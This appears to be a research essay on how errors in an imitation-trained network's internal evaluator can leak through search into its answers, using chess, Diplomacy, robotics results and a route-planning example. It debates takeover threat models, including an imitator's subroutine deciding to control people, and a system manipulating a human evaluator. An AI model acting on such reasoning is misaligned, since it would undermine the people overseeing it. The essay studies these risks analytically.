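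A network could also contain more accurate information than its evaluator's scores suggest. The essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argues that language models are trained to predict human errors, which they can do without being equally prone to error, just as an actor can play a careless person without being careless. A network could correctly estimate the pass at 75 minutes outside the evaluator and still use the dispatcher's figure of 50 when selecting a route. Commenters disputed the essay's broader claims about how language models think, but this narrower point follows from the training loss.

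### When do errors survive training?

An evaluator error leaks only when the search selects an overrated candidate, D forwards it, and the overseer chose differently. When this combination occurs during training, the updates discourage it. The gradient and the loss arithmetic suggest, but do not prove, that it can survive in five circumstances, several of which can occur together.

If all the training villages near the pass have 40-minute valley roads, any estimate above 40 minutes for the pass gives the right answers under hard selection, so 50 and 75 fit the data equally well. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of problem unidentifiability. The error leaks once the firm serves a village unlike those in the training data, with a slow enough valley road.

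Training may not penalise an error much, if at all, when the questions that cause it are within the range of the training data but rarely come up. Suppose the firm has records of 15,000 routes, and the evaluator goes badly wrong only when a certain bridge is closed and the van is full, which happens on one route in 20,000. The chance that the records contain no such case is 47 per cent. If they contain one, and the imitator gives the wrong route a probability of 90 per cent, the average loss rises by only 0.00015 nats.

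**More search in use than in training.** A search through 100 candidates rarely hits the one-in-10,000 blind spot described earlier, so the blind spot adds only about 0.01 nats to the training loss and is easy to miss. If the firm later searches through 10,000 candidates, it will usually hit the blind spot. Hubinger and colleagues describe a related case, suboptimality alignment, in which a model behaves well only because its search is too limited to find the strategies that its objective really favours. Extra search is possible only if the network can search for longer in use than in training, as the recurrent Sokoban player can when it gets extra steps.

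**A small network may lack the capacity to repair the evaluator.** To evaluate mountain roads well, the evaluator may need to represent gradients, surfaces and the weight of the load. If mountain deliveries are rare, using the same parameters to predict the dispatcher's habits in town may reduce the loss more. The network might still avoid leakage with a crude rule in D that replaces every mountain route. But if the dispatcher uses the pass to reach villages that have no other road, that rule causes new mismatches.

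An imitator that chooses one turn at a time while the van is moving can drift into situations the overseer never visited. If its evaluator rates a turn too highly, the van can end up on a mountain road where the dispatcher has never sent one. The evaluator's ratings of the surrounding roads are inaccurate too, so another mistake becomes more likely. This cannot happen within a route that the imitator writes all at once each morning.

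### What does the theory of imitation guarantee?

Imitation learning theory treats the imitator as a rule for choosing actions, whether or not it plans. Its guarantees therefore cover leakage along with every other source of mismatch, but they depend on assumptions that are more restrictive than they may appear.

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) analyse the drift problem. Suppose the imitator makes a mistake on a fraction ε of steps in the situations the overseer visits. Its chance of making at least one mistake in T steps is then at most Tε. In the worst case, the mistake comes at the start and the imitator never recovers, so every later step is wrong. The expected number of mistakes can therefore approach T²ε. With 100 steps and a mistake rate of 1 in 10,000, that is 1 mistake per sequence, compared with 0.01 if the imitator always recovers immediately.

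This bound requires only that ε can be measured in the overseer's situations and that the cost of each step has a limit. It is a worst case, but a planner whose evaluator fails off the usual roads might come close to it. Ross and Bagnell also propose two training methods that gradually shift control from the expert to the imitator over many episodes, so that training includes situations the imitator brings about. If it is possible to recover from a mistake, these methods can reduce the growth from T² to roughly T.

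Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that ordinary imitation can do much better than the old bound suggests if it uses the logarithmic loss. *Behaviour cloning* is their field's term for training on recorded expert behaviour without further contact with the expert. They measure the mismatch between imitator and expert over whole sequences, with the squared Hellinger distance:

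D² = Σ (√p(s) − √q(s))²,

where p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that the imitator and the expert give to a sequence s. D² runs from 0 for identical behaviour to 2 for no overlap. If the imitator is the best fit to n expert sequences from a set of N possible policies, and the expert's own policy is in the set, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 ln(N/δ) / n.

If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the imitator's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most 4R·D², where R is the range of possible total rewards. If the imitator also uses the same weights at every step, the length of the sequence affects the bound only through R.

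The proof avoids the drift problem by counting whole sequences. If the dispatcher directs one van and the imitator directs another, and both leave the same depot in the same conditions, the vans are in the same place until their first disagreement. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same whichever van one follows, and the shortfall is at most R times that chance. The logarithmic loss adds up over the sequence, as in the example of 100 steps, so it directly reflects this chance. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer sequences did not make the imitator worse relative to the expert.

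Leakage is still possible under this guarantee. The guarantee applies to new sequences from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't cover villages unlike those in the records. It also requires a lot of data when applied naively to a neural network. A network with a million weights of 16 bits each has up to 2^(16,000,000) settings, so ln N is about 11 million. With 15,000 recorded routes, the bound on D² is about 1,500, which is uninformative because D² can never exceed 2. Networks often generalise far better than this count implies, but the evidence for that comes from experience with networks, not from the theorem. If the expert sometimes varies its actions, the guarantee also improves more slowly with n, roughly as 1/√n instead of 1/n.

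The assumption that the expert's policy is in the set is hard to satisfy in distillation, because a fast network has to copy a slower system. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what happens when this assumption fails, and give distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as an example. They construct problems in which some available model is within a squared distance of ε² from the expert, but training on the logarithmic loss picks a model whose squared distance grows in proportion to ε²H, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of tokens in a sequence.

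With ε² = 0.001 and H = 100, the distance could be on the order of 0.1 even though a model a hundred times closer was available. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token has this weakness in the worst case. A different method avoids it in principle but takes too much computation to be practical. For an imitator with a planner, limited capacity can therefore lead to a larger error than that of the best available network. The result does not show that real distillation usually behaves this way.

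Stronger protection is possible if the imitator can ask for help. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) analyses an imitator that keeps several models of the overseer, whom the paper calls the demonstrator, and updates each model's weight as it sees more answers. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the leading models assigns to it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator. Suppose one model of the dispatcher gives the valley 95 per cent and the pass 5, and another gives the valley 60 and the pass 40. The imitator picks the valley 60 per cent of the time, picks the pass 5 per cent of the time, and asks the dispatcher the other 35 per cent.

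If the true model is on the leading list, the imitator acting by itself never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would, so it gives zero probability to an exploiting answer that the dispatcher would never give. Ordinary imitation loss is a weaker constraint. It averages over the overseer's answers, so an exploit increases the loss only by taking probability away from those answers. Cohen and colleagues also prove that requests for help become rarer over time, and that events that are very unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. Unlike Ross and Bagnell's setting, theirs does not require the environment to restart after each episode.

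The guarantees require the true demonstrator to be among the models from the start. They also require the threshold α, which determines how many models count as leading, to be well below the true model's prior weight. If α is a hundredth of that weight, the true model stays among the leading models throughout with probability at least 99 per cent. The results about events also assume that the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

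In a toy example with about half a million models, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and none of the simulated clients it served left. The theoretical limit on the number of requests is much weaker, since it contains the factor α⁻³, which is 10⁴² in that example.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that in many realistic settings no model on the list will match the demonstrator exactly. For a planner, the danger is that the models share an error. If every leading model of the dispatcher relies on an evaluator that estimates 50 minutes for the pass, they will agree on the pass, and the imitator will take it without asking the demonstrator.

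## How does an explicit planner change what an imitator outputs?

If engineers add a search to an imitator after training, the imitation loss doesn't correct what the search selects. Comparing the imitator's answers with and without the search shows how much a selection criterion can make them differ from what the imitated person would say or do. Most of these comparisons use board games, because servers record millions of human moves and every game has a result.

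### Adding search to a model of human chess players

McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained nine chess networks called Maia to predict the moves of ordinary players. Each network learned from 12 million games on the website Lichess between players in one rating band. The lowest band starts at 1100 and the highest at 1900. A Maia network also estimates the probability of winning, so a Monte Carlo tree search can use its move predictions to propose moves and its win estimates to evaluate positions.

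The networks predicted 51 to 53 per cent of moves by players near their own rating band. Adding a search of just ten *rollouts*, or simulated lines of play, lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Longer searches had about the same effect, so McIlroy-Young and colleagues left search out of Maia.

The drop means that search made Maia less like the human players it imitates, but it doesn't mean that Maia played worse. The chess engine Stockfish plays far better than most of the people in these tests, even when limited to a depth of 15, yet it never predicted more than about 41 per cent of their moves.

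Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, tried search on three of the Maia networks and found that it could make them more accurate. The result depended on a setting, c, that controls how closely the search follows the imitator. At each position, the search explores the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c·τ(a)·√N / (n(a) + 1).

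Here Q(a) is the average value estimate so far for move a, τ(a) is the probability the imitator gives it, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all moves. With a large c, the search mostly tries moves a human would probably play, while with a small c it follows the value estimates. Maia's developers had used a standard engine's settings in related work, and Jacob and colleagues tried a different range.

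The table gives their results with 50 rollouts, for the Maia network trained on the highest band and for a Go network trained on professional games. The win rates are against the same network without search, and a draw counts as half a win.

| Setting c | Chess moves predicted | Chess imitation loss | Chess win rate | Go moves predicted | Go win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | 1.440 | – | 57.8% | – |
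| 10 | 53.6% | 1.429 | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 1.422 | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 1.418 | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 1.443 | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 1.529 | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

Jacob and colleagues smoothed the search's output before calculating the loss, because the loss would otherwise be infinite whenever the search never explored the move the human played.

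Down to c = 2, search made both networks stronger and better at predicting humans, probably because the humans were planning and the imitators had not fully learned to. Without search, this Maia network plays hundreds of rating points below the people it imitates. Search also helped more when the humans had longer to think, raising accuracy by 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games and by about 2.2 points in fifteen-minute games with extra time for each move. For the network trained on the weakest players, search raised accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and at c = 0.5 it lowered accuracy from 51.1 to 47.4 per cent.

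With c below 2, the chess network predicted human moves less well but won even more games. Most of the extra departures from human play, or at least the ones that mattered most, must therefore have been improvements against this opponent. The imitation loss does not reward these improvements, so a developer who chose c to minimise it would pick about 2 and give up the stronger play at 0.5.

### How much can one wrong score change?

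The setting c acts as a penalty for departing from the imitator. Jacob and colleagues also developed a search with an explicit penalty, based on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If τ is the imitator's policy, the search looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a)·Q(a) − λ·KL(π‖τ), where KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a)·ln(π(a)/τ(a)).

The weight λ sets the cost of moving away from τ. With fixed scores Q, the best policy is

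π(a) ∝ τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ).

Each extra unit of score multiplies a move's odds by e^(1/λ). Suppose the imitator gives a move a probability of 1 per cent, which is also how often the human plays it. All the moves are equally good, but the evaluator scores this move one unit too high.

| λ | Probability of playing the overrated move | Rise in imitation loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1% | 0 |
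| 1 | 2.7% | 0.007 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 5.3 |

The move's probability would rise by exactly the same amount if it really were one unit better, so lowering λ increases the effect of both improvements and errors.

A low imitation probability gives only limited protection against an overrated move. If the move's imitation probability is τ, it becomes more likely than all the others together once the error exceeds λ·ln((1 − τ)/τ). This threshold is 4.6λ for a move with a probability of 1 per cent and 13.8λ for one with a probability of one in a million, so a move that is 10,000 times rarer needs an error only three times as large.

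Tree search behaves somewhat differently. A result by Grill and others (2020), which Jacob and colleagues use, shows that it approximately maximises the same kind of objective, but with the divergence measured in the opposite direction, KL(τ‖π). The best policy is then

π(a) = λ·τ(a)/(α − Q(a)),

where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, the overrated move now gets 10 per cent at λ = 1, 80 per cent at λ = 0.2 and 90 per cent at λ = 0.1. The effective λ is about c/√N, so c = 2 with 50 rollouts corresponds to roughly 0.29.

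But a short tree search would usually end before trying this move, so it would never get the evaluator's inflated score for it. While all the scores look equal, the search tries moves roughly in proportion to their imitation probabilities, so it typically reaches a 1 per cent move only after 70 to 100 tries of the others. The searches in the table stopped at 50 tries. If c stays fixed, a longer search makes leakage easier because it examines less likely moves and lowers the effective λ.

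### Diplomacy and the problem of predicting other players

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They reveal their orders simultaneously, so a search that alternates between players doesn't work. Jacob and colleagues studied a version in which players cannot talk to one another.

Their search takes up to 30 likely actions for each player from an imitator of human play. A value network trained on human games scores the resulting positions. Over 512 rounds, the search adjusts each player's policy in response to the others, while the KL penalty keeps each policy close to the imitator's.

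With λ = 0.1, the search predicted human orders as accurately as the imitator did, and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the imitator. With λ = 0.001, it predicted humans less accurately than the imitator but scored higher still. If the value estimates use the same 0 to 1 scale as Diplomacy scores, overrating an action by 0.01 at λ = 0.001 multiplies its odds by about 22,000. The limit of 30 likely actions is then the main protection against a strange choice.

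The search with the penalty set to λ = 0.001 scored about 5 per cent higher than searches without a penalty, and it was also better at predicting humans. One would expect this if the searches without a penalty were selecting overrated actions.

Another explanation is that a small penalty also applies to the search's predictions of the other six players, which makes those predictions more human and improves the scores. The experiment can't separate this benefit from the benefit of following wrong scores less closely. The advantage was also less certain against a more varied set of opponents, where the version with λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9 per cent and a search without a penalty averaged 31.3 per cent, each with a standard error of 0.7.

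An earlier agent, DORA, shows the problem with predicting other players more clearly. It learned by playing against itself, without human data. It was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but in the seven-player game it did poorly with agents other than itself. It also predicted only 29.1 per cent of human orders. Its evaluator had learned what an action was worth among copies of DORA, which can be quite different from what it is worth among people.

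In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) combined self-play with the KL penalty to train an agent called Diplodocus. The search draws λ at random on each round, so it allows for some players who follow human habits closely and others who follow the scores. Diplodocus itself plays with a low λ. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of it had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games. Judged by these results, its departures from human play were beneficial overall. The tournament did not test search alone, because self-play had also trained the value network.

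### Searching longer where people think longer

The chess model Allie can be used to separate the effect of search from that of self-play, because all of its training data came from human games. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained it on 91 million games from Lichess. Given the moves so far and both players' ratings, it predicts the next move, how many seconds a human would take over it, and who will win. The last prediction serves as the evaluator, and it correlates with the results of human games about as well as Stockfish's evaluations do.

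Allie's *adaptive search* sets the number of rollouts in proportion to the predicted thinking time, with an average of 50 per move. Zhang and colleagues compared this with a search that always uses 50 rollouts and with Allie playing without search. They tested these and two other systems in 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. Each version was meant to match its opponent's rating.

| Version of Allie | Average difference from opponents' rating | Estimated rating against 1100-rated players | Estimated rating against 2500-rated players |
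|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 127 | 1134 | 2136 |
| 50 rollouts for every move | 80 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Adaptive search | 49 | 1196 | 2528 |

Against the strongest players, adaptive search raised Allie's rating by nearly 400 points, almost exactly to the level it was imitating. Search removed many mistakes that players of this strength do not make, so selecting moves by the evaluator's score made Allie more like the players it was imitating.

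Against 1100-rated players, the same search moved Allie slightly further from its target, from 34 points too strong to 96 points too strong. The search presumably improved Allie's moves, but an imitator of weak players should not play better than they do.

Both kinds of search predicted 55.9 per cent of human moves, compared with 55.7 per cent without search. Adaptive search was more accurate only for players rated 2300 and above. A few moves can decide a chess game, so an overall gain of 0.2 percentage points in accuracy is compatible with a gain of 400 rating points. The small difference could also be the net result of larger changes in both directions. For example, search might have corrected 5.2 per cent of all predictions and spoiled 5.0 per cent.

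### Learning what to search for from demonstrations

In these games, the result provides a target for the evaluator. A robot that learns only from demonstrations has no such target, so it must also infer what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. SAILOR, the robotics system introduced in the first section, does this with a reward model that learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the robot's own. Training lowers

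(average score of the robot's situations) − (average score of the expert's situations),

so situations score highly if they look like ones the expert reached. A high score is only indirect evidence of success.

The search corrects an imitator's plan for a robot arm's next eight actions. It rates each corrected plan by adding the reward model's scores along the way to a value estimate for the final situation. It tries 256 sets of corrections, then samples again around the better ones. After several rounds, the robot carries out the first action and plans again.

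Across 12 simulated tasks, such as opening a door and stacking blocks, SAILOR succeeded more often than an ordinary imitator trained on the same demonstrations. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* reports that the imitator stopped improving at around 100 demonstrations and still did worse than SAILOR with 200, about ten times as many as SAILOR had. The imitator is prone to the drift described in the previous section, whereas a search can find a way to recover if its reward model has learned roughly what the expert's results look like.

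The developers also tested whether a larger search would exploit the reward model. After training, they increased the number of samples to eight times the usual 256 and measured whether the robot actually completed the task. Success rose up to 256 samples and did not fall beyond that, and they reported no exploitation.

Several features of the design may explain this. If the search leads the robot to an overrated situation during training, that situation becomes part of the robot's own data, and the next update to the reward model tends to lower the situation's score. The search also stays near the imitator's plan, and the final value estimate includes a penalty for disagreement among five value networks.

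The test was fairly mild, however. If each round were a simple best-of-n search, going from 256 to 2,048 samples would raise the chance of hitting a one-in-10,000 blind spot from 2.5 to 19 per cent. The reward-model experiments described earlier used up to 60,000 candidates. SAILOR samples in several rounds at every step, so it has more chances to find a blind spot than this comparison suggests, but the test still provides little evidence about much larger searches.

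### Telling an improvement from an error

A win rate or success rate measures only the net effect of a search. Suppose a search changes ten of an imitator's moves in a game. Nine of the changes raise the chance of winning by 2 percentage points each, and the tenth lowers it by 10. The player's chance of winning rises by 8 points overall, even though the search overrated the tenth move.

Improvements therefore outweighed errors in the game results for Allie, Diplodocus and the networks that Jacob and colleagues tested, and in SAILOR's success rates, but there may still have been errors. The original Maia experiment measured only agreement with humans, so it can't show which effect was larger.

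These averages don't explain Allie's late blunders, which players mentioned repeatedly in a survey after the games. Allie may have learned some of them from people, who also blunder, and its predictions of human moves are most accurate near the end of the game. Others may be moves that the evaluator overrated, or mistakes by the imitator that the search failed to correct.

Chess researchers could classify such moves one at a time. They know what the human played and what the imitator would have played without search, and a strong engine can judge both of those moves and the one the search chose. McIlroy-Young and colleagues graded human moves in a similar way. They converted Stockfish's evaluations into chances of winning and counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's chance by at least 10 percentage points.

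The search can improve on the human's move, but when it replaces a good move with a blunder, the likely cause is an error in the imitator's evaluations. Researchers could check by rerunning the search with Stockfish's evaluations instead, which is the test for leakage from the first section. If the search then picks the human's move, the imitator's error caused the blunder.

This check works best on positions where the human chose well. With a 1100-rated overseer, accurate evaluations will often lead the search away from the human's move to a better one.

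## Are there good reasons to expect the errors to stay inside the network?

A planner inside an imitator could make mistakes that never reach the imitator's answers, and two arguments from the debate about AI risk suggest that this should be normal. Cohen and Hutter argue that such a planner only returns a plan, and nothing in the network has to carry it out. Alex Turner (2022), in *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans*, argues that an intelligent system that wants good results has reason to avoid plans that fool its own judgement. Both arguments were about dangerous AI, so they need some adapting to apply to ordinary wrong answers.

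### A plan that nothing carries out

Cohen and Hutter are answering what they call the Rational Subroutine Argument, which they attribute to a 2023 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. According to this argument, an imitator that can simulate people choosing means to an end must itself contain a subroutine that can choose means to an end, and that subroutine will discover that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends and will take control of them.

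They reply that a planner needs a goal, a set of available actions and a description of what those actions do. Suppose the goal is to manufacture computers, and the actions are keystrokes that send emails and move money out of a bank account. The planner returns a list of keystrokes. No computers get made unless something presses the keys, and nobody has shown that any part of an imitator would press them.

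One exception would be a planner whose available actions were to write its result, a set of values, into the computer's memory. Such a planner would carry out its plan just by finishing. But an imitator uses its planner to work out what a person would do, and people don't act by writing values into an imitator's memory. Imitation therefore gives the network no reason to set its planner that problem.

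Their wider conclusion, that imitators would probably not cause human extinction, also relies on how easily one could distinguish an imitator that did so from any human. A van on the wrong road is much harder to notice, because a person might have sent it there.

Leakage occurs if the later layers, D, read the values the planner wrote and the answer depends on them, even if nothing carries out the plan. How much of an error gets through depends partly on the question.

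Suppose a van leaves at 9:00 for the village that is 60 minutes away by the valley road and 75 by the pass. The evaluator estimates that the pass takes 50 minutes, so the search selects it. Suppose also that the imitator uses the same search and time estimates to answer three different questions.

| Question | Answer with correct scores | Answer with the pass scored at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Which road should the van take? | Valley | Pass |
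| When will it arrive? | 10:00 | 9:50 |
| Will it arrive before noon? | Yes | Yes |

The error doesn't leak into the answer about noon, because correcting the scores wouldn't change that answer. It would leak if the question were whether the van will arrive before 9:55. The error is contained here because the question is coarse, and the lack of anything to carry out the plan doesn't help contain it.

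When someone asks which road to take, the planner's result is the answer. Cohen and Hutter are right that nothing in the network drives the van, but the driver acts on that answer. People also act on the output when an imitator writes repair instructions, computer code or financial advice.

Cohen and Hutter discuss a case of this kind, in which an imitator continues a story about a superintelligent character who takes over the world. They argue that this would be harmless even if the character's actions were connected to the internet, because human authors can't write a plan that would really work, so an imitator of them wouldn't either. But this argument relies entirely on the limits of human planning, which protect against plans that are too effective but not against a slow road that the evaluator mistakes for a fast one.

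### Does imitation need only human-quality planning?

Cohen and Hutter describe human planning as "not laboriously optimized, a bit lazy, pretty high quality". They contrast it with optimal planning, which would use every available resource, and say that anyone who claims that simulating optimal planning helps to predict people at all would have to justify it.

This premise does not imply that the network's search is small. The imitation loss depends on the answers, and a network might produce answers of human quality with a larger search and a worse evaluator. A small search would be reassuring about leakage because it would seldom reach one of the evaluator's rare blind spots.

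The model with normal errors illustrates how much the dispatcher and the network could differ. Suppose the dispatcher compares three routes, and the errors in his estimates are half as large as the real differences between routes (s = 0.5). The route he picks has an expected true value of 0.76. A network whose errors are three times as large as the real differences (s = 3) can reach the same average by comparing about 70 routes, but it overrates its choice by 6.8 on average, compared with 0.19 for the dispatcher.

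The network and the dispatcher would choose equally good routes on average, but the routes would often differ, and those differences would raise the imitation loss. Training therefore puts some pressure on the network to evaluate routes as well as the dispatcher does, if it has the capacity and data to learn to. The premise about human-quality planning can't replace that pressure, because it concerns only the quality of the answers. It also doesn't apply when the overseer plans better than a person, as an amplified overseer might by comparing many candidates.

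### Would training clear the errors out?

Krueger worried that an imitator might learn to plan better than the person it copies. Cohen and Hutter reply that machine learning scores a model by how well it explains the data. If a slightly different model explains the data better, an advanced learning algorithm will probably find it. An evaluator that estimates 50 minutes for the pass differs only slightly from one that estimates 75.

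As explained in the section on training, this correction happens only if some training question exposes the error and the gradient reaches the evaluator. Cohen and Hutter accept a similar limit. If every recorded action in some context happened to be optimal, nobody could tell from those records whether a human or an optimal planner had chosen them. But they argue that a predictor has to fit the whole dataset, and that following one rule in most contexts and another in a few would be oddly cumbersome.

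That answer helps with errors that many questions share, such as misjudging all steep roads, but not with errors about a road that is slow for its own reason, such as a single-lane tunnel with a long red light.

They also discuss a subroutine whose only useful job during training is to approve the output of another part of the network, which predicts what people do. A constant "yes" would do this job equally well, so they expect training to replace the subroutine or reuse its weights. They don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on the network's design. By similar reasoning, training would probably remove a planner whose results D always discarded, along with its errors. But the dispatcher's imitator keeps its planner because the planner is usually right on the plain, so the mountain errors can persist.

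One of their illustrations suggests how an error could get worse during training. A network learns to name the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. If developers stop training it on recordings, it gets worse at naming artists as the shared weights adapt to pictures. Similarly, if a firm stopped making mountain deliveries, further training on town routes could make the evaluator's mountain estimates less accurate while the imitation loss kept falling.

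In another reply, Cohen and Hutter consider a subroutine that decides which calculations the network should run to make an accurate prediction. They argue that this subroutine needs to model the effects of its choices only within the computation, up to the moment the network answers. A model that also covered effects on the outside world would be more complicated and no more useful. This is a reason to expect the subroutine to have no objectives beyond the answer. It could still make the answer worse, for example by devoting several layers to traffic when the slope of the road mattered more.

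### Wanting good results and wanting a high score

Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. The first cares about working hard. The second cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as hard work, and he consults a mental model of her to predict her ratings. If this model overrates neat handwriting, the second child has a reason to practise handwriting instead of mathematics, but the first does not.

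He makes the same point with two versions of a man called Bill. One Bill wants diamonds. When he finds that his are gone, he considers calling the police, and he decides not to spend time on other theories about where they went because he expects that would make him less likely to find them. The other Bill wants only to believe that he has diamonds, and studies neuroscience to get better at deceiving himself. Both evaluate their options, but a plan that wrongly looks as if it will produce diamonds is a success only for the Bill who wants the belief.

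This difference can keep errors out of a system's behaviour only if three things are true. The system's goal has to be the result rather than the score. It has to have information that its scores can be wrong, and some estimate of when. And it has to be able to use this information, for instance by not considering the kinds of plan that it is likely to misjudge. According to another participant in the discussion, this requires the system to predict what would happen if it chose its plans by a certain method, as well as what would happen if it followed a certain plan. It might then predict that searching every possible plan for the highest score would probably turn up one that it had scored too highly by mistake.

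Turner accepts that such a system can make mistakes. A commenter called tailcalled imagined the hard-working child reading some popular neuroscience, deciding that brain surgery would make him less distractible, and asking a friend to operate. Turner agreed that the child could make this kind of mistake and that the plan would be overrated, but he claimed that the child isn't looking for overrated plans.

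He later clarified that he wasn't objecting to every use of an evaluator. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun isn't maximising an evaluation in his sense, unless a high rating is the only thing they want.

By that standard, the dispatcher's imitator looks fairly safe, since imitation training never rewards a high score for its own sake. But the winner's curse doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Someone who honestly picks the best-sounding of five afternoons will still, on average, expect more fun than they get. Turner's distinction is therefore a reason to expect smaller or rarer errors, and he describes the curse as a matter of degree.

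### Replies to Turner

One commenter argued that if the evaluator is a person outside the system who reads its plans, the system can raise its score by manipulating that person, which may be dangerous. An evaluator inside the system can also give a bad plan a high score, but the commenter didn't see any connection between this kind of error and dangerous actions, or any reason for it to get worse in more open-ended situations.

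Turner answered that he had meant internal evaluators all along. He thought open-ended situations did make evaluation harder, because more can happen in them and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with plan length. For example, a choice of four roads at each of 20 junctions gives about 1.1 trillion routes. An evaluator that badly overrates one route in a billion would overrate about 1,100 of them. A search through every route would find these errors, but a search through 30 ordinary routes almost certainly wouldn't.

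The commenter's distinction matters for safety, but it does little to rule out leakage. If an internal evaluator misjudges the pass, the error leads the imitator to recommend the wrong road, though not to manipulate anybody.

Wei Dai, another participant, doubted that people avoid fooling themselves. Turner had noted that when people fall for scams and cults, somebody else has usually shaped the idea to win them over. Wei Dai replied that many strange religions, ideologies and philosophies come from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions for themselves. Wei Dai added that an AI as capable as a whole human society might have to search through as many ideas, and would then come across as many bad ones. Turner agreed that people sometimes fall for such ideas, but thought this didn't affect his point about systems built to maximise a score.

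Turner also describes how competing desires can lead a person to mislead himself. Someone who wants a golden laptop may tell himself that buying it will stimulate the economy and so help people, because this appeals to his wish to do good. Turner expects this to stop in agents smart enough to settle such conflicts internally. This mechanism seems less likely in an imitator, because different parts of the network don't earn separate rewards. Wei Dai's point applies more directly, because a search can find an overrated route even if nobody designed it to be overrated.

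Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suspected that Turner was really objecting to simple evaluators that never change and must judge an enormous range of plans. An evaluator could instead combine a billion learned patterns, and would work about as well without a few of them. After the two talked, Turner attributed the apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing and added the clarification about evaluations being the only goal.

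An imitator's evaluator may well contain a great many patterns. But developers usually stop changing a network's weights when training ends, so its evaluator would normally stay fixed from then on.

Byrnes also asked who decides what counts as an error. Suppose a programmer wants a machine to make diamonds, and the machine's idea of a diamond differs slightly from hers. If it finds an easy way to make something that fits only its own idea, she sees it exploiting a loophole, but by the machine's standard it has found a good way to make diamonds. The definition of evaluator error in the first section uses the overseer's standard, which in this example is the programmer's. A system may therefore leak errors under that definition even if it tries hard to avoid what it counts as errors.

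Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, asked how one would get a child who values exactly the right thing. He imagined a child who values doing challenging, hard work, and so takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. In his view, a person's values are many separate influences on decisions, each active in certain situations, and weakening one usually does little damage.

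Shah answered that the problem is an influence that favours the wrong thing, rather than a missing influence. If training accidentally rewarded a plan that produced pictures of diamonds, the system might keep favouring plans that produce pictures. The same distinction applies to scoring routes. An evaluator that ignores one school crossing is wrong by a minute or two on a few routes, but if it gives credit for having few turns, a search can keep raising the score by removing turns.

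Shah also rejected the idea that an evaluator has to be perfect. Its errors don't matter if the system can't find and exploit them. For an imitator, this means comparing the evaluator's accuracy with the strength of the search it has to withstand.

### Is softer selection enough?

Several participants thought that a realistic planner would never search all plans for the highest score. One compared human planning to an image generator that a second network steers towards a description. The generator keeps the pictures plausible, and the steering only nudges them. If people plan like this, an absurd plan with a high score may never come up, because the part that generates plans would rarely produce it.

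An imitator has something similar if its proposer has learned from the overseer's answers. A proposer trained on the dispatcher's routes will mostly suggest routes that he might have written. This could keep errors inside the network more reliably than a goal of avoiding them, because it works even if no part of the network represents the evaluator as unreliable.

Shah pointed out, though, that considering only two or three plans doesn't provide any safety by itself, because they presumably aren't random. The process that produces them may already have favoured overrated ones. If the proposer starts from an ordinary route and removes turns until the evaluator's score stops rising, its three suggestions may all be worse than three routes chosen at random from the dispatcher's records.

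Another suggestion was to choose among the candidates less sharply, using the exponential weights from the section on training. One commenter argued that always picking the candidate with the highest estimate selects for noise, and that softer selection is the right way to deal with uncertainty. Wei Dai wasn't convinced, because softer selection still picks an option almost every time if its estimated value is far above the others.

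Some arithmetic supports his doubt. Suppose two roads take equally long, the evaluator overrates one of them, and the softness T is 5 minutes. The network picks the overrated road 55 per cent of the time if the error is 1 minute, 88 per cent if it is 10 minutes and 99.3 per cent if it is 25. Softer selection therefore protects mainly against errors small compared with T. Raising T to 25 minutes would reduce the 99.3 per cent to 73, but the network would then also choose a road that really is 10 minutes slower about 40 per cent of the time.

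### A planner that doesn't know when it is wrong

Turner's argument concerns a system that takes into account that its judgement can fail, which the simplest planning subroutine cannot do. If the subroutine's only information about travel times comes from the evaluator, then "find the fastest route" and "find the route with the best score" are the same instruction, so Turner's distinction between pursuing diamonds and pursuing a high evaluation makes no difference to what the subroutine does.

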